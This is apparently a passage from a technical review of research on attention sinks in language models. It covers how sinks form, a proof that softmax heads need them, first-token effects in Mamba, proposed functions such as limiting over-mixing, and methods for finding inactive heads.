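The combined attention on these two tokens rose rapidly early in training and then stayed between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sinks' value vectors shrank while the first token's score advantage over other tokens continued to grow. In the stable state, all other tokens should give a sink nearly the same score. To test this, the researchers added 128 different random tokens to the end of the text, one at a time. The scores for the sinks varied much less than those for other tokens.

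They found similar trends in 128 short Wikipedia excerpts, but judged the evidence for the predicted logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

These observations are consistent with mutual reinforcement, but they don't show that one change caused the other. Both could depend on something else the model is learning. A stronger test would keep the sink's value vectors at a normal length throughout training and check whether the scores still rose.

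The theory also doesn't explain which tokens become sinks. Llama 2 and OLMo use the first delimiter as well as the first token, while Llama 3.1 8B uses only the first token on ordinary prose. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Llama 3.1 was trained on more code, where delimiters carry more meaning. Code made up about 17% of its training data and at most 8% of Llama 2's. OLMo fits this explanation poorly. It has a sink at the period, even though its data came from a collection of three trillion tokens, of which about 411 billion, or 14%, were code.

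### What the optimizer adds

In OLMo, the norm of the first token's residual stream grew linearly throughout training. The same happened in three-layer toy models, but only with certain optimizers.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which is more commonly used to train language models, also divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. When Guo and colleagues replaced Adam with SGD, the sinks remained but the unusually large residual norms disappeared.

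The proposed explanation depends on normalization. Let $m$ be the size of the first token's residual stream in the direction that gives it a high attention score. Once $m$ is large, increasing it further barely changes the normalized vector, so the gradient on $m$ shrinks roughly as $1/m^3$. Under SGD, the steps shrink with the gradient and $m$ nearly stops growing. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the steps stay about equally large and $m$ grows linearly. A simulation of $m$ alone also showed growth nearly stopping under SGD and continuing linearly under Adam.

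If this is right, much of the size of massive activations serves no purpose, because Adam keeps enlarging them after they stop improving the predictions. This agrees with later 7B training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which models kept their sinks without massive activations. But the comparison between Adam and SGD comes only from small models on a toy task.

### A task that requires a sink

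Ran-Milo defined a task and proved that any softmax head that solves it must have a sink, however the head was trained. Describing how training produces a sink can't show whether the sink is avoidable, because a different training method might find a solution without one.

Each sequence has $L$ tokens, represented as vectors. The first is BOS, and one of the others, at a random position $j$, is a trigger. Three coordinates mark whether a token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates, of which there are at least two, hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. The correct output is

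$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the trigger token, the head has to average all the tokens after BOS, and add nothing at any other position. This is a simplified version of what heads such as the apostrophe head in Gemma do.

The single-layer theorem concerns the worst error a model makes on any possible sequence. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every softmax model with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

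$$\Pr\big[\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \text{ at every position } i \ne j\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In other words, as the model approaches a perfect solution, the weight on BOS must approach one wherever there is no trigger.

### The proof by contradiction

For positions before the trigger, the proof assumes that a model solves the task almost perfectly but often gives some ordinary token a weight of at least $\gamma$ when it should add nothing. It then derives a contradiction:

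1. The first token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero. The value vector of BOS must therefore have a length of at most $\eta$.
2. Shorten the sequence to BOS, the ordinary token $z$ and the token attending to it. Removing tokens never lowers the softmax weights of those that remain, so $z$ still has a weight of at least $\gamma$. The output must still be almost zero, and a similar argument with just two tokens shows that the attending token contributes almost nothing. The value vector of $z$ must therefore have a length of at most $4\eta/\gamma$.
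3. If this happens often enough, it must happen for two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and are otherwise identical.
4. Place each of them between BOS and a trigger $t$. The correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by half the difference between $z$ and $z'$. But BOS, $z$ and $z'$ have almost no value vectors, so the model can output only some multiple of the trigger's value vector.
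5. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ can change the length of that output but not its direction. With at least two content coordinates, one can choose a pair whose difference points in another direction. The model can't produce that difference, so its error can't be small.

For example, suppose the error is at most 0.001 and an ordinary token gets a weight of 0.1 when the head should add nothing. That token's value vector can then have a length of at most 0.04. But when the next token is the trigger, the correct output at the trigger includes half of the ordinary token's content, which would have to come from the same short vector.

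The second step also rules out cancellation, in which a head outputs zero by balancing several value vectors against each other, because this fails in a sequence with only one ordinary token. Positions after the trigger need a separate argument. The correct output for a trigger in second position is the trigger itself, so the trigger's value vector has to be long, and later tokens must therefore give it almost no weight.

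### The same task with ReLU attention

Ran-Milo then shows that a head without softmax can solve the task perfectly and never attend to BOS. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. In this version, the head divides each score by the number of available tokens after BOS:

$$\alpha_{ik} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ik})}{i-1}$$

The score is 1 when the attending token is the trigger and the other token is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each of the $j-1$ non-BOS tokens gets a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which gives exactly the required average. At every other token, the weights and the output are zero.

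The difference comes from the fixed total. The proof applies to any kind of attention whose weights always add up to at least some positive amount, not necessarily one, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of another.

Trained single-layer models behaved as predicted. On 1,000 test sequences, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on BOS at every position without a trigger. The ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on BOS.

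### Limits of the necessity result

The result for several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at some position without a trigger, so most layers and positions could have no sink.

It also covers only stacks of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs. Such a stack acts like a single head, in which the second token's overall weight on itself is the product of its weights on itself in all $D$ layers. If each of these weights is at least $\varepsilon$, the product is at least $\varepsilon^D$, and the single-layer contradiction applies again.

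With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four layers, that product can be as low as 0.0001, and the proof requires an error well below that. The models that Ran-Milo trained stopped at an error of about 0.01, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have sinks, and the sinks they formed are separate evidence. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads had a sink. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, some heads had a sink, but a head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention.

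In a complete transformer, a later MLP layer could remove anything unwanted that a head adds, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem also doesn't show that heads in language models need an output this close to zero. Most heads in Mistral 7B are rarely dormant, so the task describes only some heads well.

The theorem also doesn't explain why OLMo and other models without a BOS token use the first word as the sink. In the task, BOS is the only token that never changes, so the head has only one candidate.

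### Is softmax the cause?

Ran-Milo calls the softmax constraint the "fundamental driver" of sinks. Experiments on small tasks support this. Guo and colleagues also trained their one-layer model with ReLU attention, and it learned both parts of Bigram-Backcopy within 200 steps. The score of BOS did not rise, and its value vector did not shrink.

The most important test used real text. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between zero and one without considering the other scores:

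$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

A head can now make all its weights small at once, so it doesn't need a token to absorb the rest. Sinks did not emerge in these models at sizes up to one billion parameters. Even the largest is much smaller than the models in which researchers usually study sinks, but it is far closer to them in size than the toy models are.

Gu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that sinks result "at least partially" from normalization. Removing softmax can prevent sinks even if softmax is only one of several conditions that sinks need. If an architecture without softmax also had sinks, they must have at least one other cause.

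### First-token attraction in Mamba

The Mamba architecture reads tokens in order and updates a hidden state of fixed size, so it has no queries, keys or attention weights. Ran-Milo writes that sinks do not appear in models based on Mamba, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports them in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

To look for attention in a model that has none, one can expand the updates to the hidden state and calculate how much each earlier input affects each output. Mamba processes its inputs in many separate channels. In one channel, the output at token $i$ is

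$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad A_{ij} = (x_i^\top S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\;e^{-a \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta(x_k)}$$

where $x_j$ is the full vector of token $j$ and $u_j$ is its coordinate in this channel. The first factor measures how well the two tokens match under a learned matrix $S$. The second, $\Delta(x_j)$, is how strongly the model writes token $j$ into the hidden state, and the exponential is how much of it remains after the later updates. Researchers call the coefficients $A_{ij}$ "hidden attention".

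The paper treats each channel as a head and applies the usual threshold of 0.3 to the first token's average coefficient. It samples 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and uses 170 texts of 16 tokens. The sink rate rises with depth, and the first token dominates in the last layers.

But these coefficients can be negative and don't sum to one, so they aren't shares of a total. If the coefficients at some position are 0.5, 3 and −3, the first token passes the threshold although it has the smallest effect per unit of input. In another channel, the first token would not count as a sink if its coefficient were 0.2, even if all the others were near zero. A sink rate for Mamba therefore isn't comparable with one for a transformer.

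The paper's attention maps concentrate heavily on the first token, but they show the coefficients after a softmax, which imposes a normalization that Mamba lacks. Even so, the first token's coefficients in late layers are probably much larger than the rest, at least in some channels. For softmax to give one of 16 tokens 90% of the weight, that token's coefficient must exceed the others by about 5 if the others are equal.

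The first token can also have a large coefficient and still contribute little, because the model multiplies the coefficient by $u_1$, much as a transformer multiplies an attention weight by a value vector. The sink rate for Mamba leaves out $u_1$.

### Does the Mamba theorem explain a sink?

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* supports its measurements with a theorem. It treats a deep model as a continuous process in which normalized token vectors move on a sphere as they pass through the layers. Each token depends on itself and the tokens before it, so the first token depends only on itself. Under certain assumptions, the later tokens converge exponentially to the first token's direction or its opposite from nearly all starting points.

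The assumptions are strong. All channels must use the same $\Delta$ and decay rate $a$, and the matrix $S$ must be symmetric. The main version also uses the same parameters in every layer, although an extension lets them vary between layers if they converge quickly with depth.

Even if these assumptions hold, convergence to the first token is different from attention to it. Suppose all tokens have converged to the same vector. Then the match $x_i^\top S x_j$ and the step size $\Delta$ are the same for every pair, so the coefficients differ only in how long ago the model read each token:

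$$A_{ij} \propto e^{-a\Delta\,(i-j)}$$

The most recent token has the largest coefficient and the first has the smallest, which is the opposite of a sink. The theorem doesn't explain the concentration measured in Falcon-Mamba-7B, though it may describe how representations become similar.

The Mamba result doesn't contradict the necessity theorem either, because the theorem applies only to architectures with normalized attention. It is only weak evidence against the broader claim that softmax causes every case of first-token attention, at least until someone measures actual contributions in Mamba. If the effect holds up, it probably has a different purpose there, because a Mamba channel doesn't need a sink to stay inactive. It can output zero whenever the current token matches nothing in the hidden state.

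## Does the sink do anything besides letting heads rest?

The no-op account explains what sinks do for individual heads. Several research groups argue that sinks also serve the model as a whole. They propose that sinks keep tokens from blending together, compress the model's representations, label groups of tokens, give tokens a common point of reference, or carry information about the whole input.

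### Over-mixing

Each attention layer adds an average of other tokens' values to every token. Averages tend to resemble each other, so repeated averaging can make tokens hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that deep models learn sinks to slow it down.

The extreme case is rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with nearly the same vector. If $X$ is a matrix with one row per token, and every row of $\bar{X}$ is the average of those rows, rank collapse means that

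$$\lVert X - \bar{X} \rVert_F < \Delta$$

for some small $\Delta$, where the left side is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. In a stack of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, but they can still suffer a milder form called representational collapse. If a text ends with the same token twice, the final vectors of those two tokens get closer together as the text before them grows.

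To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final vector at token $i$ changes when the initial vector at an earlier token $j$ changes slightly. The change travels along paths. In each layer it either moves to a later token through attention or stays where it is, through attention to itself or the residual stream. For one layer with several heads $h$, the strength of a step from token $k$ to token $i$ is

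$$\bar{\alpha}_{ik} = \delta_{ik} + \sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ik}$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i$ and $k$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. For a model with $L$ layers, the sensitivity then satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{i k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1 j}$$

where $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

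The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later token passes through it. Any attention to the first token therefore weakens the paths between the other tokens. With three tokens and two layers of one head each, the sum over paths from the second token to the third is 0.94 if the heads spread their attention evenly. It falls to 0.11 if the second and third tokens each give the first a weight of 0.9 and split the rest evenly.

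The effect compounds with depth. If all $H$ heads in every layer give the first token a weight of $s$, the path sums from all the other tokens total $(1 + H(1-s))^L$. With one head per layer and 32 layers, the total is about 4.3 billion when $s$ is 0 and about 21 when $s$ is 0.9.

For this reason, Barbero and colleagues expect larger models to have stronger sinks. They expect the same of models trained on longer texts, but the total above doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so the second prediction relies more on a separate result, that softmax attention can't stay sharply focused as texts keep getting longer.

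The formula also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, so lowering that limit doesn't guarantee that the actual sensitivity falls. Its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token changes how much attention it gets.

### One changed word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how much the vectors changed throughout Gemma 7B. When they left out BOS, the change spread much more strongly and the attention maps of four example heads were much smoother.

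In a second test, they asked Gemma to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The final vectors were farther from their average with BOS than without it, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. However, this measure doesn't correct for vector length, so longer vectors can look more distinct even if their directions are equally similar.

This is causal evidence that BOS limits mixing in Gemma as trained. It is weaker evidence that training produced the sink to limit mixing, because Gemma normally has BOS at the start of its input. Small models trained with a fixed BOS broke down without it, and the extra mixing in Gemma may be part of a similar breakdown. The no-op account also predicts this result, since heads without a sink add ordinary tokens' values at full strength.

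A comparison with models trained without sinks, such as the sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues, would avoid this problem. If the effect of changing a word spread no further in those models, preventing over-mixing would not require a sink.

### Training length and model size

To test the effect of context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training sequences. With sequences of 128 tokens, the models formed almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with training length up to 2,048 tokens, then leveled off. All the models reached similar losses.

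Some of this increase may come from how they measured it. The sink rate covered only the first 64 tokens of each test text, and Gu and colleagues found that a model's measured sink rate tends to fall as the test text gets longer. If two heads each give the first token 5% of their attention at the last position of their training sequences, and all other tokens have equal attention scores, then on a 64-token text the head trained on 128 tokens would give the first token an average of 25%, and the head trained on 2,048 tokens would give it 79%. Only the second would count as a sink head at a threshold of 0.3.

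In one of the 7B training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, computing the training loss only on late positions removed most of the sinks. This also fits poorly with the idea that long contexts create the need for sinks, since late positions have the longest contexts.

The evidence on model size comes from the Llama 3.1 family. Barbero and colleagues measured sink rates on 170 texts, with a threshold of 0.8. The last column is calculated from the others:

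| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

The sink rate rises with size, as predicted, but this could also be because a layer needs only a limited number of heads at once and the rest are idle. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, but about the same number of heads per layer that lack a strong sink. Depth, heads per layer and total size increase together in these three models, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

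Models can predict equally well with very different sink rates. In their packing experiments, Barbero and colleagues trained two models in which tokens could attend only within their own document. The model without BOS had a sink rate of 28%, and the one with BOS at the start of each document had a rate of 83%, but both had a loss of 2.67. A third model, with BOS fixed at the start of every sequence, had a sink rate of 91% and the same loss.

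If strong first-token sinks were necessary to prevent harmful over-mixing, the first of these models should have been worse. It may have had sinks at other positions, since the sink rate covers only the first. Models this small may also have too few layers for over-mixing to do much harm. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make it harder to use the small models as evidence for the theory.

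### Compressed representations

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects sinks to another pattern, called a compression valley. In the middle layers of many models, the tokens' vectors appear to use far fewer directions than in the early and late layers.

They measure it with the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the matrix $X$, which describe how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The share of direction $k$ and the entropy of these shares are

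$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If all the vectors lie on a single line, $p_1$ is 1 and the entropy is 0.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector is enough to produce low entropy. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let $a$ measure how closely the others align with it, from 0 to 1. Then

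$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + a}{c + 1}$$

Massive activations give the first token's vector in Llama 2 7B a length of about 3,044. An ordinary token's vector has a length of about 13 if each of its 4,096 coordinates has a size of about 0.2. Even in a text of 1,024 tokens, the first token's squared length is then about 55 times the total for all the other tokens ($c \approx 55$). At least 98% of the total squared length therefore lies in one direction, and the entropy is at most about 3% of its maximum.

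In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the first token's vector suddenly grew longer at about the layer where entropy fell and sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in its length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. In Pythia, all three patterns emerged around training step 1,000.

The researchers also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to BOS in Llama 3 8B. The massive activations did not form, the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero, and the normalized entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. This is good causal evidence that massive activations produce both the sink and the compression in this model. It doesn't show that the sink causes the compression, or that either one helps the model.

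Sinks and compression can also occur separately. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models that kept their sinks after an ablation removed the compression. The 7B models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without massive activations also kept their sinks.

It is also debatable whether this is compression in any useful sense. The entropy covers the whole matrix, including the first token, so it can collapse without any change in the other tokens. In the compressed layers, the other tokens' alignment with the first one contributed little, so the drop comes almost entirely from the first token's row. The model normalizes each token separately before every layer, so the length of the first token's vector doesn't reduce the information in any other token.

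Classifiers trained on the vectors from individual layers provide a stronger argument that compression is useful. They performed best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the model and 10–20% worse on early and late layers, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer that classification benefits from compression, but this is a correlation across layers, which differ in many other ways.

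Results from Evo, a DNA model, also count slightly against this idea. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that massive activations, a stronger first-token pattern and compression all appear at layer 11. Yet it recommends layer 10 for classification, just before the compression fully sets in. That choice relied partly on geometric measures, so it doesn't settle whether compression helps.

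Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine these observations into a theory with three phases. Early layers mix information broadly, middle layers use sinks to stop most of the mixing, and late layers attend to specific tokens, often the current or previous one. The theory agrees with the over-mixing account, but they also describe attention to BOS as an approximate no-op. On 20,000 web texts, sink strength in middle and late layers depended on the text, as one would expect if heads rest when they aren't needed.

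### Catch, tag, release

A sink could also label tokens. If a head attends to one sink from the first half of a text and to another from the second half, and the sinks have different value vectors, the head adds a different vector to each half. Later layers can use these vectors to tell the halves apart. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls this "catch, tag, release" because the sink catches the tokens' attention, its value vector tags them, and they return to the residual stream with the tag.

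They illustrate the idea with a small model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 4, 7, separator, 2, 6, the correct answer is 4. Each number token has two coordinates, the number itself and a tag of −1. The separator has a number of 0 and a tag of $-s$, where $s$ is very large. The model has two attention layers:

1. In the first layer, the 2 and the 6 attend almost entirely to the separator, whose value vector is $(0, s)$. Their tags become about $s - 1$. The 4 and the 7 can't attend to the separator because it comes after them, so their tags become 0. The separator attends to itself, which cancels its own tag.
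2. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with large tags. It gives the 2 and the 6 equal weight and outputs their average.

The separator is a sink by any measure of attention, but attending to it has a large effect on the head's output because its value vector is extremely long. The second layer depends on that vector.

According to the paper's abstract, tasks such as averaging "necessitate" this mechanism, but the theorem shows only that a model with these particular weights computes the average. It does not show that every model that computes the average must work this way.

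The evidence from a real model comes from a layer 3 head in Phi-3 Medium, where some tokens attended to one sink and others to a second. The head's outputs formed groups based on which sink each token attended to, and similar groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. This evidence is correlational. The groups could have persisted without any later layer using them, and they could reflect some other difference between the two parts of the text.

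Zhang and colleagues also intervened indirectly, by removing half of Phi-3's parameters with three pruning methods. One method, OATS, preserves a low-rank part of each weight matrix, which acts along only a few directions. The sinks in an example head survived OATS but disappeared when the researchers deleted the low-rank parts from that layer's query, key and value matrices. The other two methods removed a sink in another example head.

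On a multiple-choice exam, the three pruned models did about equally well when the prompt contained no worked examples. With more examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, one of which didn't improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help a model separate the examples. But the pruned models differ in many other ways, and OATS may preserve more of what the model uses to learn from examples.

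Zhang and colleagues suggest that tagging explains sinks that appear later and depend on the text, and that the no-op and bias accounts correctly describe the first-token sink. A tag from the first token would reach almost every token, so it could separate them only by its strength.

Other work suggests that not all sinks are alike. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes later sinks in some models as "fundamentally different from BOS sinks", but leaves open how they affect performance. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses a classifier to detect a model's false statements from attention maps. The classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, although its inputs did not include value vectors. Those sinks are unlikely to be no-ops, but they may predict errors without causing them.

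### A common reference point

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, propose that sinks give a model something like the origin of a coordinate system, a shared point through which tokens can compare their positions and meanings. They distinguish three arrangements. Llama, Mistral and Gemma have a single reference point at BOS. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones, often at commas. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have one at each end of the text.

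Their evidence comes mostly from treating attention maps as networks, with tokens as nodes and attention as links. They ran 500 Wikipedia sentences through the models and calculated properties such as how closely each network resembles a star. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all strong links led to one central node.

However, any attention map with a strong first-token sink looks like a star, including a map of heads at rest. Ruscio and colleagues also removed the sinks from the attention maps and calculated how much the maps changed. This calculation doesn't ablate the model, so it doesn't test whether the model can still represent how tokens relate to each other without a sink.

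They also measured the direction of the changes to the tokens' vectors. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the changes pointed almost exactly along BOS's value vector, with a similarity of 0.97, which fell to about 0.5 in later layers. A high similarity doesn't show that the changes were large, because a head that gives BOS nearly all its attention adds a vector in that direction even if the vector is tiny.

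The proposed explanation for the position of the sink has a mathematical problem. Ruscio and colleagues argue that rotary position encoding gives the first token an advantage because it is the only one the encoding doesn't rotate. But if $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

$$(R_i q) \cdot (R_j k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)$$

Adding 1,000 to every position would rotate the first token but leave every attention score the same, so the first token's usual lack of rotation can't make it special.

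The three types also don't match the position encodings as closely as the theory requires. GPT-2 has absolute position vectors, like BERT, but its main sink is at the first token alone. The causal mask, which GPT-2 has and BERT lacks, explains this difference more simply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found a strong first-token sink in Qwen2 7B, which is closely related to one of the models that supposedly have several weaker reference points.

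The reference-point account is the least tested of the five because its evidence is correlational, and we would expect to see most of it even if sinks were no-ops.

### Information about the whole input

Vision-language models, which read both images and text, turn an image into a series of tokens, one for each patch. Su and colleagues describe sinks in these models both at BOS and at image patches with little content, such as background. Some recent research suggests that these sinks carry information about the input as a whole and that later tokens use it.

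In a model with a causal mask, BOS can't carry information about the prompt, because its vectors are the same for every image and every question. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let BOS attend to all the image and text tokens at one layer while the model processes the prompt. They change nothing else, and the model needs no further training.

They compared this with ordinary prompting for step-by-step reasoning, in four vision-language models. The scores are average accuracies on four benchmarks:

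| Model | Step-by-step prompting | With BOS reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.62% | 74.27% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 77.26% | 78.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.96% | 68.25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.69% | 73.88% |

The gains are consistent but small, ranging from 1.2 to 1.7 points, with reported standard deviations mostly around one point. An earlier method, OutRo, also lets sinks attend to later tokens, but that change alone improved results very little on questions about video and audio.

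This is causal evidence that a model the researchers have altered can use information placed in BOS. It doesn't show that BOS normally has this function.

The change also made BOS a weaker sink, and more attention went to tokens with content. Heads may attend to BOS less because its value vector is no longer harmless. But the change alters BOS's key too, which could lower its attention scores regardless of its value vector.

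Sinks at image patches are different because a patch can attend to BOS and all earlier patches, so it can collect information from much of the image. In a vision transformer without a causal mask, it can collect information from the whole image. The carrier account is therefore plausible for these sinks, but attention maps alone can't show whether they carry anything.

### Which accounts are compatible

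The over-mixing and no-op accounts are compatible. A head that gives the first token 99% of its attention passes little information between other tokens, whatever the reason for the sink. If many heads do this, the whole model mixes less. Barbero and colleagues use the apostrophe head in Gemma as an example of how sinks limit mixing.

Training could produce the pattern by rewarding each head for not adding something harmful at a particular token, or by rewarding the model for keeping its tokens distinct. The similar losses at very different sink rates fit the first explanation better, at least in small models. In a model with 126 layers, both pressures could be strong.

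Compression is compatible with both accounts. It results mainly from massive activations, which often help form the sink, and a head can rest on the first token whether or not the entropy is low.

If a sink supplies a tag or other information that later layers need, attending to it isn't a no-op. A model can still contain both kinds of sink. Most heads may attend to the first token as a no-op, while a separator or image patch later in the sequence supplies a tag or a summary.

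Even the first token could provide a very simple tag. A dormant head adds nearly the same small vector every time, and later layers could in principle use that vector to detect that the head is dormant.

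## How can one tell whether a head is really inactive?

A head is inactive on an input if setting its output to zero barely affects the model's performance on that input. Attention weights alone can't establish this. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. In many of the heads with the largest effect, every token attended to the first token. The paper then dropped every head whose attention to the first token had grown at all positions between two training checkpoints, so it may have excluded heads that the model uses.

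Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also processes video and audio. Two of the heads each gave sinks about three quarters of their attention, so they would look alike in an attention map. Removing one raised accuracy on both parts of a test for audio-visual errors, by 0.9 and 0.5 points, while removing the other lowered it by 3.4 and 0.5 points. Chance may explain some of this difference, since these are probably the most extreme of several hundred heads.

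### Twelve scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested which measurements best predict that a model can do without a head. The work grew out of *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), which compared only two. The newer paper uses six:

- the average attention weight on the first token
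- the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head focuses on a few tokens
- the norm of the first token's value vector
- the average norm of all value vectors
- the norm of the head's output at the last token
- the average norm of the head's output over all tokens

Each also has a relative version, divided by the average over all heads in the layer, which makes twelve scores. For the average output norm of head $h$, in a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, the relative version is

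$$r_h = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \lVert o_i^{(h)} \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \lVert o_i^{(g)} \rVert}$$

A head counts as potentially inactive if $r_h$ is below a threshold.

The researchers applied the scores to 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The main test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each question, they scored all the heads, zeroed the ones that the score flagged and recorded the model's answer, so the set of zeroed heads could differ from one question to the next. By varying the threshold, they found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. They repeated this on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. These are the averages over the 14 models:

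| Benchmark | Heads zeroed, using weight on the first token | Heads zeroed, using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

On MMLU, the relative output norm was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and the first-token weight was best for 3. On average, the first-token weight missed more than 7% of a model's heads.

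The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new scores because the last column uses whichever of eleven scores did best for each model on that benchmark. The best of eleven will usually beat a single alternative even if all are equally good. But the relative output norm alone also did better than the first-token weight. In three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report both scores on MMLU, they could zero 8.6% of heads on average using the relative output norm, compared with 2.6% using the first-token weight.

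Results for individual models are also noisy. On PIQA, selecting heads by first-token weight found no removable heads in Llama 3.1 8B but 31% in the version trained to follow instructions. The paper finds that this training hardly changes the distribution of the scores, so the difference probably depends on where each accuracy curve happens to cross the 1% line.

### Why the first-token weight misses heads

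A score based on attention to the first token can miss inactive heads, partly because the sink is often another token. OLMo 2 7B divides its attention between the first token and a later one, and Qwen2.5 7B uses the second token as its main sink. A head's output norm can detect inactivity in either case because it doesn't depend on where the sink is.

The first-token weight also needs a different threshold for each kind of text. To flag 15% of the heads in the instruction-trained OLMo 2 7B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set it at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. Giving the first token 8% of its attention is too little to suggest that a head is inactive. The thresholds for the relative output norm varied much less, from 0.435 to 0.473.

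Those thresholds also show how weak this definition of "inactive" is. With a threshold of 0.457, a head counted as inactive may still add almost half as much as the average head in its layer. The model can do without that output on a particular question, but the head isn't necessarily doing nothing.

### Comparison with sink rates

These percentages are far below typical sink rates. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero at most 17% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, while Barbero and colleagues counted 46% of the model's heads as sinks, even with the strict threshold of 0.8.

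The remaining 29% may not all be sink heads that do something important. The sink rate counts heads by their average attention, while the ablation result is the largest group that the researchers could remove together with only a small loss in performance. A head outside that group might still be removable alone. The 17% may also include heads that aren't sinks, and the two studies used different texts. The comparison does show that a sink rate of 46% is not evidence that a model could lose 46% of its heads.

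### Removing the same heads from every text

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* argues that inactivity is mostly a fixed property of a head. It reports "head collapse", in which only a fixed subset of heads consistently contributes to text generation while the others stay inactive. If so, it should be possible to remove the same heads for every input.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by its average attention to BOS on MMLU questions. In Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, removing any one high-scoring head mostly left MMLU accuracy unchanged. They then permanently removed the 12.5% of heads with the highest scores, leaving the first and last layers intact.

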